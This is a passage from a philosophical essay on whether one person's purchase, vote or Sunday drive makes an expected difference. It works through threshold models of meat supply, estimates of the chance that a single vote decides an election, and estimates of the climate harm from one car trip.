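Isaacs and colleagues have a stronger reply, based on the effect of large changes in demand. Economists have estimated that if Americans bought a million more chickens, farms would raise only about 760,000 more, because the higher price would lead other buyers to cut back. If the buffers permanently absorbed most purchases, the effect of a million purchases would be much smaller. Suppose shops sent their orders by carrier pigeon and only one pigeon in ten arrived. Both a single purchase and a million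 purchases together would have a tenth of their usual expected effect.

A buyer might still be in an unusually flat stretch, as Richard's customer is, and have a much smaller effect than the average of a million buyers. To know this, she would need a very precise forecast of how many chickens other people will buy. Isaacs and colleagues suppose that her forecast for the whole United States is a bell curve with a mean of 9.6 billion chickens a year and a standard deviation of 10 million. The chance that the total falls within any particular stretch of a million is then at most 4 percent. Even if the effect of one more purchase varied wildly within such a stretch, her expected effect would average over most of the variation. They calculate that a single purchase adds at least 0.76 − 0.04 × 2 = 0.68 chickens in expectation. The 2 comes from their assumption that a million purchases never add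 more than two million chickens.

They don't want readers to take 0.68 literally. The figure depends on the estimate of 760,000 and on the assumption that learning how many chickens people buy would tell her nothing about how farms respond to sales. But it doesn't require evenly spaced thresholds or small buffers, and most people's forecasts of national chicken sales are surely wider than this one. *Ethical Veganism and Free Riding*, however, calls attempts to show that individual vegans make a difference unsuccessful or at best inconclusive.

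Budolfson's electricity example is less convincing than his meat example. He says that turning off the lights at home has essentially no expected effect on how much power the plants produce, because the change is too small for the producers to measure. But the energy a lamp uses has to come from somewhere, so turning it off may still have an effect of the usual size, even if nobody can measure it.

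### Several thousand burgers to a steer

Aylsworth and Pham (2020), in *Consequentialism, Collective Action, and Causal Impotence*, complain that both sides rely on toy examples, whose inventors can choose any chance of making a difference. They try to estimate that chance for Jack, who eats a burger every Friday at the American chain In-N-Out. For simplicity, they assume that the chain slaughters its own cattle and doesn't respond to wider changes in the economy.

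An average steer yields 570 pounds of usable beef, enough for 4,560 burgers of two ounces each. Some beef goes to waste, so they multiply by a number w between 0 and 1, which gives 4,560w burgers per steer. If c customers buy a burger on a given day, the chain needs

⌈c / 4,560w⌉ steers

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. With ten million customers and w = 0.9, it needs 2,436.6 steers' worth of beef and has to slaughter 2,437.

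Jack makes a difference only if the number of steers would be lower without him. He has no idea where the day's total falls between one threshold and the next, so his chance of making a difference is 1/(4,560w), or 1 in 4,104 if w = 0.9. This chance doesn't depend on the number of customers, because a chain with ten times as many customers has ten times as many thresholds, spaced just as closely. The fact that Jack is one customer among ten million therefore doesn't show that he can't make a difference.

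Jack's ignorance is reasonable. Suppose that each of 100 million people independently has a 1 in 10 chance of coming on a given day. The chain then averages ten million customers a day, and the daily total has a standard deviation of 3,000 even for someone who knows that average exactly. Because the thresholds are 4,104 burgers apart, that spread makes Jack's position between them almost completely uncertain.

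The model also shows that waste can increase the effect of a purchase, whereas Budolfson's buffers reduce it. If a tenth of the beef spoils no matter how much the chain sells, each steer provides fewer burgers, so each burger requires more of a steer. Spoilage lowers the effect of a purchase only if the chain throws away less when it sells more. A shop that orders a fixed surplus on top of its expected sales wastes a lot, but its orders still rise and fall with its sales.

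Aylsworth and Pham estimate that, because a chicken feeds only two or three people, someone who gave up a weekly chicken sandwich would save a bird about every other week. On their model, a consequentialist should therefore be much keener to move people from chicken to beef than to get Jack to give up burgers. If growth hormones raised the yield of a steer to 600 pounds, or 4,800 burgers, the case against each burger would weaken slightly. They find it odd that such details matter so much, and conclude that expected value can't support a general rule against buying meat.

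They are right that it can't support a rule that ignores the details, but the details seem less arbitrary than they suggest. People have to kill far more chickens than cattle to get the same amount of meat, and that difference should matter in a theory based on the number of animals killed. On their assumptions, Jack's burger kills an expected 1/4,104 of a steer, which is exactly an equal share.

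They also say that Jack is highly unlikely ever to affect a single steer, even if he eats a burger every Friday for thirty years. This is inconsistent with their own numbers. Thirty years of Fridays is about 1,560 burgers, which account for 0.38 steers in expectation. If the weeks are independent, the chance that at least one burger makes a difference is about 32 percent.

### When the whole group is out of reach too

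Suppose printing shirts does harm and Budolfson is right about Richard's customer, so consequentialism allows her to buy one. Chappell argues that this is no objection to consequentialism. If the customer really can't affect how many shirts Richard prints, it is correct that she need not avoid buying one. The theory would face a problem only if it were collectively self-defeating, meaning roughly that people who all followed it successfully would together cause something bad by the theory's own standards.

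Chappell therefore compares how many people would have to change what they do to get past the buffers with how many would change if morality required it. Suppose Richard will sell 15,000 shirts as usual, and 500 consequentialists are wondering whether to buy one too. Reaching the threshold would take 3,001 extra buyers. All 500 can buy a shirt without any real chance of adding to production, so consequentialism allows both each individual purchase and all 500 together.

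Hedden gives a similar case that requires no arithmetic. Everyone would starve if nobody produced food, but hardly anyone thinks it wrong to choose a different job, because we know food production is nowhere near the point where one more person leaving would matter.

A group of 5,000 consequentialists deciding whether to buy could reach the threshold together. Chappell says that none of them would have a basis for being unusually confident that the buffers will hold or that her own act won't matter. This is true as long as they don't know what the others will do. But suppose each expects the other 4,999 to buy. She then expects other people to buy about 20,000 shirts, well past the threshold. With a standard deviation of 500, her own purchase adds only about 0.001 shirts in expectation. Unless a shirt does hundreds of times more harm than she gains from owning it, she is right to buy one,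 and so are the rest. Together they add 5,000 shirts that nobody would have had to print if they had all stayed away. Chappell's reply works when the threshold is too far away for the group to reach, but a large group that expects to overshoot it can still do harm together while each member acts as consequentialism recommends.

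## One vote in an election: estimating the chance of being decisive

A two-candidate election has a single threshold, like Richard's rule for printing more shirts, but the total is often much closer to it. A vote can change the result only if the other votes are tied or one short of a tie, so its expected effect depends on how likely that is. Published estimates for American presidential elections run from about 1 in a million to 1 in 10²⁶⁵⁹. Real differences between states explain some of this range, but the implausibly small estimates come from one way of modelling voters.

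### Voters as coins

The coin-toss model, which political scientists call the binomial model, treats each voter as an independent toss of a coin with a known bias. If polls put a candidate called Daisy at 50.5 percent, each voter has a 50.5 percent chance of voting for her under the model. Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky used this model in *Democracy and Decision* (1993), and the philosopher Jason Brennan adopted it in *The Ethics of Voting* (2011).

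With an even number n of other voters and a bias p, the chance of a tie is

P(tie) = C(n, n/2) × pⁿᐟ² × (1 − p)ⁿᐟ² ≈ √(2/πn) × [4p(1 − p)]ⁿᐟ²

where C(n, n/2) is the number of ways to choose half of the voters. The square root is the chance of a tie when the coins are fair, about 1 in 1,250 for a million voters. The term in brackets is the penalty for any bias. At 50.5 percent it is 0.9999, which looks harmless, but raised to the power of 500,000 it shrinks to about 2 × 10⁻²². The chance of a tie is then roughly 1 in 10²⁵.

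Jason Brennan's example has 122,293,322 voters, as in the 2004 presidential election, and a candidate whose victory would be worth $33 billion to the public. If each voter has a 50.5 percent chance of supporting her, one more vote for her is worth $4.77 × 10⁻²⁶⁵⁰ in expectation. In *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome*, Barnett (2020) repeated the calculation with 50 percent, a difference too small for any poll to detect, and the value of the vote rose to more than a million dollars.

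### Voters as a forecast

The other approach, which I. J. Good and Lawrence Mayer proposed in 1975, starts from a probability distribution for the candidate's share of the vote. Its width should reflect how wrong such forecasts tend to be. With n voters, the possible shares lie 1/n apart, so the chance of an exact tie is approximately

P(tie) ≈ f(0.5)/n

where f(0.5) is the probability density at a share of one half. Gelman, King and Boscardin (1998), in *Estimating the Probability of Events That Have Never Occurred*, use this formula for each American state.

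Suppose again that there are a million voters and Daisy's expected share is 50.5 percent, but the forecast is a bell curve with a standard deviation of two percentage points. The density at one half is 19.3, so the chance of a tie is about 1 in 52,000. A rougher calculation gives the same answer. Daisy's share has about a 19 percent chance of falling within half a point of 50 percent, and that band contains 10,000 possible vote counts, so each has a chance of about 1 in 52,000.

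The table gives the chance of a tie among a million voters on both models.

| Daisy's expected share | Coin-toss model | Forecast with a standard deviation of 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 1,250 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 50.1% | 1 in 9,300 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 50.5% | 1 in 10²⁵ | 1 in 52,000 |
| 51% | 1 in 10⁹⁰ | 1 in 57,000 |
| 52% | 1 in 10³⁵¹ | 1 in 83,000 |

### Why the answers differ so much

When a million people toss independent coins, their individual deviations almost entirely cancel out. The standard deviation of Daisy's share is only 0.05 percentage points, or 500 votes, so with her half-point lead, a tie is ten standard deviations away. In the forecast model, the standard deviation is 20,000 votes, so a tie is a quarter of a standard deviation away.

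Barnett's main objection to the coin-toss model is that it practically rules out upsets. With a million voters, a candidate polling at 49.5 percent has about a 1 in 10²³ chance of winning on the coin-toss model and a 40 percent chance on the forecast model. Barnett calculates that in Jason Brennan's much larger election, an upset on the coin-toss model is about as likely as a one-in-a-million event happening 442 times in a row. Real polls often miss by a point or two, partly because voters aren't independent. They react to the same news, and a poll that misses one kind of voter tends to miss many of them.

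We can repair the coin-toss model by treating the bias as unknown. A tie is reasonably likely only if the bias is within about a tenth of a point of 50 percent, and the forecaster can't know whether it is. If every bias from 0 to 100 percent were equally likely, the chance of a tie would be exactly 1/(n + 1). If beliefs about the bias instead follow any smooth density f, the chance of a tie is close to f(0.5)/n, which is the forecast model's formula. Ord (2023), in *Casting the Decisive Vote*, suggests letting the bias lie anywhere from 40 to 60 percent. If all those values are equally likely, the chance of a tie among a million voters is about 1 in 200,000.

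Ord also points out that some events have already occurred that should never have happened on Jason Brennan's model. In 1985, control of the upper house in the Australian state of Victoria, with 2,461,708 voters, came down to a single vote in one province. Brennan took the criticism well, calling Barnett's paper great in his blog post *The Probability of Being Decisive and the Ethics of Voting* (2020) and adding that people now generally use statistical estimates instead of the binomial model.

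### Estimates for American presidential elections

An American president needs a majority of 538 electoral votes, and almost every state gives all its electoral votes to the candidate who wins there. For one vote to decide the presidency, the voter's state has to be tied and its electoral votes have to decide the national result. These two events aren't independent. If Wyoming, which is heavily Republican, were tied, the Democrat would almost certainly have won the country by a landslide without needing Wyoming's electoral votes. The chance that one vote is decisive is therefore the chance that the state is tied times the chance that its electoral votes are decisive given a tie.

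For the 1992 election, Gelman, King and Boscardin forecast each state's result from economic data, polls, the president's approval rating and past elections. Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, used forecasts based on state polls from the week before the 2008 election. A forecaster who writes as pakremp repeated their calculation for 2016 with a forecast from election day. During the 2024 campaign, Neyman (2024), in *The value of a vote in the 2024 presidential election*, made an estimate for people deciding whether to donate to Kamala Harris's campaign.

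| Election | Estimate by | Typical vote | Where a vote counted most | Where it counted least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Gelman and colleagues | 1 in 10 million | states differ by a factor of about ten | |
| 2008 | Gelman and colleagues | 1 in 60 million (average) | 1 in 10 million (New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire, Colorado) | |
| 2016 | pakremp | | 1 in 1 million (New Hampshire, Colorado) | 1 in 30 billion (Wyoming, Oklahoma) |
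| 2024 | Neyman | 1 in 6 million (swing states) | 1 in 3 million (Pennsylvania) | |

California in 2016 shows why the two conditions have to be separated. Its electoral votes had a 61 percent chance of being critical, the highest of any state, but if they were critical, the chance of a tie there was only about 1 in 4 billion. Like Richard's customer, a Californian voter had a forecast that put the total far from the threshold.

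In such lopsided states, the estimate depends heavily on the shape of the forecast's tails. Following the 2008 study, pakremp replaced the bell curve with a t distribution, which gives large errors more probability. In the million-voter election, if Daisy is expected to get 50.5 percent, this changes the chance of a tie only from 1 in 52,000 to 1 in 55,000. But if she is expected to get 60 percent, the chance changes from 1 in 13 billion to 1 in 7.5 million. Wyoming's 1 in 30 billion is therefore much less reliable than New Hampshire's 1 in a million.

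Neyman's estimate for Pennsylvania also changed with the news. A week before the election, he recalculated it as about 1 in 1 million, because the race was still close and Pennsylvania still the state most likely to decide it. One of his readers independently got 1 in 874,000. The reader expected about 3.45 million Pennsylvania votes for Harris and 3.48 million for Donald Trump, with standard deviations of 80,000 and 90,000. The reader then multiplied the simulated chance of a tie in the state, 1 in 306,000, by a chance of about 35 percent that a tied Pennsylvania would decide the election.

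The same reader admitted thinking that 35 percent was too low, having confused an election that either side might win with one that would be close. A race can be a toss-up even when the forecaster expects an easy win, if they don't know which side will get it. If Daisy's expected share is exactly 50 percent, she has an even chance of winning whatever the standard deviation, but doubling the standard deviation from two points to four halves the chance of a tie.

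### When a vote is worth its cost

Parfit defended voting in *Reasons and Persons* by weighing the tiny chance of being decisive against the benefits to everyone the result affects. Nye updates the numbers in *Why Should We Try to Be Sustainable?* He multiplies the average chance of being decisive, 1 in 60 million, by 326 million citizens, so an average vote is worth 5.4 times the benefit the better candidate would bring to each citizen. If that benefit is $500, the vote is worth about $2,700 to the public.

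Nye argues that voting is clearly worthwhile even in Wyoming, but his example assumes a candidate whose climate policy would save 326 million lives. If the benefit were instead $500 per citizen, a vote in Wyoming would be worth about $5, which might not cover the trip to the polling station.

Barnett gives two conditions that together make a vote worth its cost. Let N be the number of citizens, b the average benefit per citizen if the better candidate wins, c the cost of voting, and d the chance that the vote makes or breaks a tie.

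- The stakes condition requires that b > 2c.
- The chances condition requires that d ≥ 1/N.

The total benefit at stake is bN. If a coin toss settles ties, a vote that makes or breaks a tie raises the better candidate's chance of winning by ½, so the expected benefit of voting is ½ × bN × d. This is at least ½b by the chances condition, and ½b is greater than c by the stakes condition.

Barnett thinks elections often meet the stakes condition. The American government raises about $10,000 per citizen each year, so a candidate who would spend it 5 percent more efficiently is worth $500 to each citizen. He concedes that two candidates may hardly differ, or that one may benefit the countryside about as much as the other benefits the cities. The value of a vote also depends on how confident the voter is about which candidate is better. If she is 60 percent confident, and choosing wrongly would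 do as much harm as choosing rightly would do good, her vote is worth a fifth of what it would be if she were certain.

Barnett derives the chances condition without a detailed forecast. He assumes that the underdog has at least a 10 percent chance of winning, and that when the favourite fails to win a majority, she comes within ten points of her opponent at least half the time. The favourite then has at least a 5 percent chance of getting between 45 and 50 percent of the vote. That range contains N/20 possible counts. He also assumes that none of these counts is likelier than a tie, because a tie is the closest to what the polls predict. So the chance of a tie is at least 0.05 × 20/N, or 1/N. If the underdog's chance is u instead of 10 percent, the bound is 10u/N.

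The assumption about narrow upsets seems safe. Barnett found twelve American Senate races from 2010 to 2018 in which the favourite lost, and eleven of them were within ten points. Ord instead assumes only that the probability distribution has a single peak, which gives a weaker bound of 2u/n, where u is the underdog's chance of winning and n is the number of other voters. In the million-voter election, where the underdog has a 40 percent chance, Ord's bound is 1 in 1.25 million and Barnett's is 1 in 250,000. The forecast's 1 in 52,000 is well above both, as expected, because both bounds allow for the worst case.

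Neither bound makes every vote worthwhile. In *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive*, Gelman (2024) notes that California has 15 to 20 million voters, yet the chance of a tie there is far below 1 in 20 million. This is consistent with Ord's bound, because the underdog in California has almost no chance of winning. The blog post *Why You Should Probably Not Vote to Change the Outcome* (2020) adds that an upset is much less likely in many states than in Barnett's examples, and that a vote that decides a state may not change the national result.

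A more basic objection is that a tie may be less likely than a clear defeat for the favourite. Liron and Enoch (2023), in *The Case for Voting to Change the Outcomes Is Weaker Than It May Seem*, suppose that Daisy is polling at 52 percent but that one group of voters is hard to reach. She will get about 52 percent if the pollsters have corrected for this and about 48 percent if they haven't. The forecast then has two peaks, with a tie in the dip between them. A terrorist attack just before the election could also produce a forecast with two peaks. Liron and Enoch cite the 2016 polls, some of which included too few white voters without a college education.

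Liron and Enoch show that Barnett's assumption can fail, but the dip between the forecast's peaks has to be very deep to defeat his conclusion. Suppose the forecast has a standard deviation of one point around each peak. The chance of a tie among a million voters is then still about 1 in 185,000, however likely each scenario is. It falls below 1 in a million only if the standard deviation around each peak is less than about 0.7 points, and forecasts are rarely that precise even when pollsters have made no systematic mistake. A voter who doesn't know where the peaks are should also average over the possibilities, which tends to make the dip shallower. Liron and Enoch tentatively doubt that she can treat this uncertainty like any other, and they don't estimate how often such dips occur.

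### Recounts and counting errors

A sceptic may say that one vote never decides a large election, because a result that close leads to recounts and court cases. In Minnesota's 2008 Senate race, which drew about 2.8 million votes, Norm Coleman led Al Franken by 215 votes on the first count. Franken led by 225 after the recount and by 312 after further challenges. Nobody could determine the exact margin.

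But when the count is unreliable, a vote can matter over a wider range of margins. As Ord explains, it may help a candidate to secure a recount, win one or avoid one. Suppose that recounts and errors can change the result whenever the margin is within 1,000 votes either way, and that each vote added to Daisy's margin within that range raises her chance of being declared the winner by 1 in 2,000. In the million-voter election, the other votes can produce about 1,000 different margins in that range, since the margin changes by two whenever a voter switches sides. Each has a chance of about 1 in 52,000, so the expected effect of a vote for Daisy is

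1,000 × 1/52,000 × 1/2,000 = 1/104,000

With a perfect count and a coin toss to settle ties, the vote's expected effect on the result is ½ × 1/52,000, exactly the same as with a blurred threshold. Blurring the threshold makes the vote more likely to have some effect but makes that effect proportionally smaller. The two changes cancel as long as the forecast is roughly flat across the blurred range, which it is here because 1,000 votes either way is narrow compared with a standard deviation of 20,000.

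Fraud can reduce a vote's expected effect to zero. One of Gelman's readers imagines an intelligence analyst who discovers that a foreign power controls the voting machines and has already chosen the winner. No number of votes would then change the declared result.

### What the vote supplies

Budolfson remarks that Parfit gave no clear guidance on how far his reasoning about voting should extend. Nye, Youngman and Williams (2024), in *Strategic collective action and the proportionality of reasons to expected benefits*, extend it a long way. They argue that the strength of a person's reason to join any collective effort is proportional to the expected benefit of her contribution, and therefore that people should spend more time on campaigning in close elections or organising unions and less on arguing with hostile strangers online. This may well be right, but it is much easier to put a number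 on a vote than on a union meeting. The vote meets four conditions that make the calculation possible:

1. The threshold is known. The law sets it at half of the valid votes, so the forecaster only has to be uncertain about the total.
2. The units are equal. Every valid ballot adds exactly one vote, which is why dividing the density by the number of voters gives the chance of a tie.
3. Somebody counts. Officials publish the total, so everyone learns how far it was from the threshold, at least to within a few hundred votes.
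4. There is a record of past forecasts. Their errors show how wide the next forecast should be.

The third and fourth conditions let people test an estimate even though large elections almost never end in a tie. Some researchers count each election with a margin of under 100 votes as a hundredth of a decisive vote, which gives them far more cases than exact ties would. Once 99 percent of the votes were in, Neyman's reader checked the Pennsylvania forecast and found that both candidates' totals were within one standard deviation of the prediction.

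A contribution that fails one of these conditions can still have a large expected effect. But if nobody knows where the threshold is, as may be true of AI safety research, forecasters have to estimate both the threshold and the total, and dividing by the number of contributors no longer gives one person's chance of being decisive. If there is also no record of similar cases, forecasters have no equivalent of past polling errors from which to judge how wide the forecast's range should be.

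## Driving for pleasure: greenhouse emissions and nearly continuous harm

Tonnes of carbon dioxide are as interchangeable as votes, and scientists count them fairly well. But no law sets the total at which they start to do harm, and the harm lasts for centuries. In "It's Not My Fault" (2005), the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong asks whether it is wrong to drive a gas-guzzling SUV on a Sunday just for fun. He thinks nobody has a moral obligation not to. He argues that his drive is "neither necessary nor sufficient for global warming", because warming will occur even if he stays at home and wouldn't occur if he were the only one driving. Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong defend the same view at greater length in "What's Wrong with Joyguzzling?" (2018).

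Asker and Stefánsson, in *Climate Change and Decision Theory*, accuse such sceptics of two related mistakes. The sceptics treat climate harm as all or nothing when it comes in degrees, and they forget that an act that will probably do no harm can still have a large expected harm. The first charge is fair against the 2005 argument, which concerns only whether there will be global warming, not how much. It doesn't refute the later paper, which also argues that one drive could at most change the timing of the harm.

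### How much one drive warms the planet

Carbon dioxide builds up in the air over time, and the harm it does depends on the total. Warming rises almost in proportion to all the carbon dioxide people have ever emitted, because two effects roughly cancel. Each extra tonne in the air traps slightly less heat than the one before, since the gas already blocks most of the radiation at the wavelengths it absorbs best. But as total emissions grow, the oceans and plants take up a smaller share of new emissions, so more of each tonne stays in the air.

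In its 2021 report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, estimated that every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted warms the planet by 0.45°C, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63°C. The date of the emissions hardly matters. After emissions stop, the oceans keep absorbing carbon dioxide, which cools the air, but they also absorb less and less heat, which warms it. These effects roughly cancel out, so the warming persists.

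The philosopher Avram Hiller takes a 25-mile Sunday drive as his example in *A “Famine, Affluence, and Morality” for Climate Change?* and puts its emissions at 14.1 kilograms of carbon dioxide or the equivalent in other gases. At the IPCC's central estimate, the drive warms the planet by

0.0141 tonnes × 0.45°C / 10¹² tonnes ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ °C

or about six millionths of a billionth of a degree.

### From warming to harm

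A damage function gives the economic loss for each amount of warming. It is a harm function with temperature in place of the number of contributors. A well-known one comes from DICE, the climate model of the economist William Nordhaus, which Bakshi (2023), in *Against Broome’s “Against Denialism”*, sets out as

D = ψ₁T + ψ₂T²

where T is the warming in degrees and the world loses a share D/(1 + D) of its income. In the 2016 version, ψ₁ is zero and ψ₂ is 0.00236, so 3°C of warming costs about 2.1 percent of income.

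If warming is proportional to total emissions and damage to the square of warming, then damage is proportional to the square of total emissions. This is the smooth curve from the first section, on which the latest contribution does about twice the average harm. At 1.5°C, damage rises at a rate of 0.7 percent of income per degree. In a world economy of $100 trillion a year, the warming from the drive costs a little under half a cent a year. If that warming lasts 300 years and the economy stays the same size, the drive costs about $1.35 in total, with no discount for later harm.

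The smoothness of such curves is partly an assumption. Modellers fit a simple formula to estimates at a few widely spaced temperatures, so we can't tell from the fit whether damage rises in small steps between them. The curve also has no large steps, such as the collapse of an ice sheet might cause. But there is good reason to expect total damage to rise nearly smoothly, because it is the sum of damage in many places, where sea walls, crops and reservoirs fail at different temperatures. If a million such local limits were scattered over the next degree of warming, the drive would have about a 1 in 160 million chance of reaching one. Its expected harm would be the same as if damage rose evenly.

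Economists disagree a good deal about the slope. In 2024, Kotz, Levermann and Wenz estimated in *Nature* that the world economy was already committed to losing 19 percent of its income within 26 years. *Nature* published a retraction in December 2025 because the results depended heavily on inaccurate economic data for Uzbekistan. The retraction removes one high estimate of the damage, but whether a drive's expected harm is zero doesn't depend on any one estimate.

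### Effects too small to notice

Some climate damage seems to increase continuously. Broome (2019), in *Against Denialism*, cites sinking water tables, which make people work harder to fetch water, and a rising sea that gradually washes away farmland. Nefsky, in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, replies that a drive might raise the sea by a trillionth of a metre without affecting how much harm the rising sea does.

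This is the same objection she raises to the torture machine, but it is weaker here. Asker and Stefánsson point out that for some climate harms, "not worse than" works like "not shorter than" for lives or "no less than" for water supplies. If no single drive shortens anyone's life, a billion drives together can't shorten one either, unless some have a different effect in combination with the rest. Two outcomes also can't be on a par in length of life, though they can be in other climate effects. Hedden notes that slight warming might make life more comfortable for some people and riskier for others, in which case perhaps neither outcome is better.

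Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong have another reason to doubt that tiny emissions matter. They think dangerous climate change may be emergent, a property of large amounts of gas but not of individual molecules. They compare the climate to an engine, where oil makes a moving part less likely to fail, but they find it implausible that one more molecule of oil lowers the probability of failure by 1 in 10²⁵.

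Chappell answers this in his blog post *Emergence and Incremental Probability* (2022). As with Parfit's pints of water, the effects of the steps have to add up to the total effect, so if a drop of 10²³ molecules lowers the probability of failure by 1 in 100, at least one molecule must lower it by 1 in 10²⁵ or more. An earlier post, *Emergence and Incremental Impact* (2020), makes the same point about the smallest harmful quantity of greenhouse gas. The probability version is better because it doesn't need a precise quantity at which the harm begins.

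Chappell's argument shows that some molecules of greenhouse gas make a difference, but it can't show which ones. A driver's expected effect therefore still depends on what she knows about how close emissions are to the next threshold or, if harm increases smoothly, about how steeply it increases at the point where she contributes.

### Eleven microseconds

The timing objection applies even if thresholds exist. Budolfson argues that if a drive takes emissions past a threshold, the rest of the planet would have done so anyway an imperceptible moment later. Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong agree, and add that it doesn't matter whether the effects come now or a second later.

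People emit about 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or nearly 1,270 tonnes every second, so without the drive's 14.1 kilograms, the threshold would be crossed only about 11 microseconds later. If crossing it triggers a single flood that much sooner and changes nothing else, the drive has done negligible harm.

But many climate harms continue once they have begun. Suppose that crossing the threshold costs the world $1 trillion a year from then on. A drive that brings the crossing forward by 11 microseconds adds 11 microseconds of that cost:

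$1 trillion × (14.1 kilograms / 40 billion tonnes) ≈ 35 cents

The harm is small but not zero. The drive also makes emissions cross every later threshold sooner, so if they will eventually cross ten thresholds of this size, the drive causes $3.50 of harm.

The 35 cents would disappear if harm that started earlier also ended earlier. The philosopher Benjamin Hale argues along these lines that postponing emissions by ten years only postpones the same harms by ten years. This may be roughly true of a drive that someone postpones. But if the driver never takes it, and nobody else burns the fuel, concentrations stay lower. If they one day fall, they will drop below the threshold a little sooner without her drive, so the harm will start later and end earlier. Hiller adds that even a delay helps, because people and other species adapt better to slower warming.

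Asker and Stefánsson make a similar reply with a graph. One curve shows the concentration of greenhouse gas over time with the Sunday drive, and another shows it without. The curves are very close together, but the added risk depends on the whole area between them. They extend that area over at least 300 years because they assume emitted gas stays in the air for 300 to 1,000 years. The oceans and plants absorb much of a tonne of carbon dioxide sooner than that, but some of it remains far longer, and so does the warming.

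While both curves are rising, the horizontal distance between them is 11 microseconds and the vertical distance is a tiny difference in concentration, so the graph and the microseconds describe the same effect. Asker and Stefánsson are right that the harm isn't zero. They also call the increase in expected harm potentially very large, but the graph alone doesn't support this, because a long, thin area between the curves can still be small.

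### When emissions stop

Nefsky allows one exception to the timing objection. If global emissions peak and then decline, and a threshold lies exactly at the peak, nobody else would have crossed it later, so every drive before then makes a difference. She thinks this coincidence is highly unlikely but accepts that it gives a single drive a tiny chance of doing harm.

For a cumulative stock, the important moment is when net emissions reach zero, which comes after the peak in annual emissions. Until then, a world that emits less each year still adds to the total. A threshold is very unlikely to lie within 14.1 kilograms of the final total, but most of the drive's expected harm may come from that possibility.

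Suppose that crossing a single threshold would cost $1 trillion a year, and that the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next 1,000 billion tonnes of emissions. At any time while the total is in that range, the probability that the threshold lies within the 14.1 kilograms added by one drive is 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁴. The drive therefore adds 1.4 cents of expected harm a year. At 40 billion tonnes a year, emissions pass through the range in 25 years, so the drive's expected harm totals 35 cents, the same as before.

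If emissions instead stop halfway and the total stays there for 300 years, the drive keeps adding 1.4 cents a year because no later driver crosses the threshold in her place. It costs about $4.40 in all, less than 20 cents of which comes from the years before emissions stop.

This calculation, like Kagan's argument, requires that the point at which emissions stop be independent of where the threshold lies. If governments knew where the threshold was and always stopped emissions well short of it, one drive would add practically no harm, like one more car on the bridge whose engineers set its limit safely above the traffic. If they stop at some total for political or economic reasons, without knowing where the threshold is, the driver can't assume this.

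### Chaotic weather

Broome's best-known reply to the sceptics relies on the instability of the atmosphere, a chaotic system in which a tiny disturbance can later lead to a completely different state. Broome expects a single Sunday drive to change the whole world's weather within a few decades. Typhoons will form at different times and places, and different people will be exposed to cholera, so the drive will cause some deaths and prevent others. He concludes that the drive is certain to do harm, good or both.

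If this is right, the drive makes a difference even if it only moves emissions forward by 11 microseconds. Nefsky answers that the difference is no more likely to be for the worse than for the better. The drive might cause one storm to hit a city and another to miss one. These chances cancel in an expected value calculation, so chaos alone gives nobody a reason not to drive.

Broome agrees that the drive is about as likely to do good as harm, but roughly equal chances needn't cancel exactly. Morgan-Knapp and Goodman argue in *Consequentialism, Climate Harm and Individual Obligations* that a walk in the park could also set off or prevent a hurricane, and that we have no reason to think either more likely. A drive is different because its carbon dioxide also traps heat, which makes worse weather slightly more likely.

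Nefsky rejects the idea that the effects of a drive skew toward harm. She thinks a drive changes only the timing of emissions, except in the case of the coinciding peak, and she sees no reason why a minute change in timing should do more harm than good. Asker and Stefánsson reply that harmful weather becomes more frequent as the concentration of greenhouse gas rises, so the extra gas from a drive is more likely to cause such weather than to prevent it.

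Their argument is stronger. Shaking a die for a moment longer may change which number comes up without changing the odds, whereas filing down one of its faces changes the odds. A walk, like the extra shaking, may change the outcome but not the odds, while a drive also changes the odds very slightly. Nefsky describes the drive as a change in timing, but the odds still change, because if emissions run 11 microseconds ahead, the concentration is slightly higher at every moment while it is rising.

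The distinction also answers two of Bakshi's objections to Broome. Bakshi argues that Broome's reasoning would make it wrong to take an unnecessary breath, since breathing out also disturbs the air, and wrong to stay at home, since whatever people do instead of driving also changes the weather. But neither disturbance shifts the odds toward harm as a drive does. Bakshi grants that the carbon we breathe out is part of a cycle in which plants absorb about as much, but says Broome can't appeal to this because only expected harm matters on his account. Broome can appeal to it, because an act that adds no carbon to the atmosphere in the long run causes no expected harm from warming.

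Bakshi is more persuasive about carbon offsetting. Broome thinks that someone who removes as much carbon dioxide from the air as she emits does no harm by her emissions. Even if the removal restores the original odds of harm, the weather will still differ from what it would have been without the drive, so by Broome's own account different people will die. He can therefore claim that offsetting cancels the expected harm, but not that it leaves nobody worse off.

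### Is the average harm a good guide?

Hiller's estimate of the harm is much larger than 35 cents. He takes the philosopher John Nolt's estimate of the harm done by an average American's lifetime emissions and divides it by the amount emitted. On this estimate, each kilogram causes 0.43 hours of serious harm to someone in expectation, and the Sunday drive causes about six hours. Hiller compares this to taking a friend for a drive and leaving her stranded for the whole afternoon. Since six hours is about a 100,000th of a lifetime, he also describes the harm as a 1 in 100,000 chance of ruining someone's life.

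Hiller's newer figures, in *Individual Climate Risks at the Bounds of Rationality*, are lower. They start from an estimate in Broome's *How much harm does each of us do?* (2021) that an average American's emissions shorten other people's lives by about half a year in total if the world responds moderately strongly to climate change. From this, Hiller calculates that car emissions shorten lives by a total of about 17 years per 100 million miles driven, or about 220 years if the response is weak. For a drive that emits 14.1 kilograms, the loss is about 3 minutes of life, or 40 minutes in the worse case. Both figures are far below six hours, though they leave out suffering that doesn't shorten lives.

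Hiller's estimates of the climate harm from driving are large enough to compare with the risk of a crash. American roads have about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles driven. Hiller thinks that someone who reasonably ignores one small risk may also ignore others that are no larger, since nobody has time to weigh everything. But on his figures, the climate harm of driving isn't clearly smaller than the harm from crashes, so drivers can't use this excuse. He also rejects the idea that a short drive does too little harm to count while a very long one does enough. If that were true, someone could drive across the United States without being responsible for any climate harm, as long as she made the trip as a series of short drives from one town to the next.

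All these figures are averages, which Hiller uses to estimate the marginal effect. He argues that because nobody knows where the thresholds are, expected harm rises roughly linearly with emissions. On a damage function like the one in DICE, the average is about half the marginal effect.

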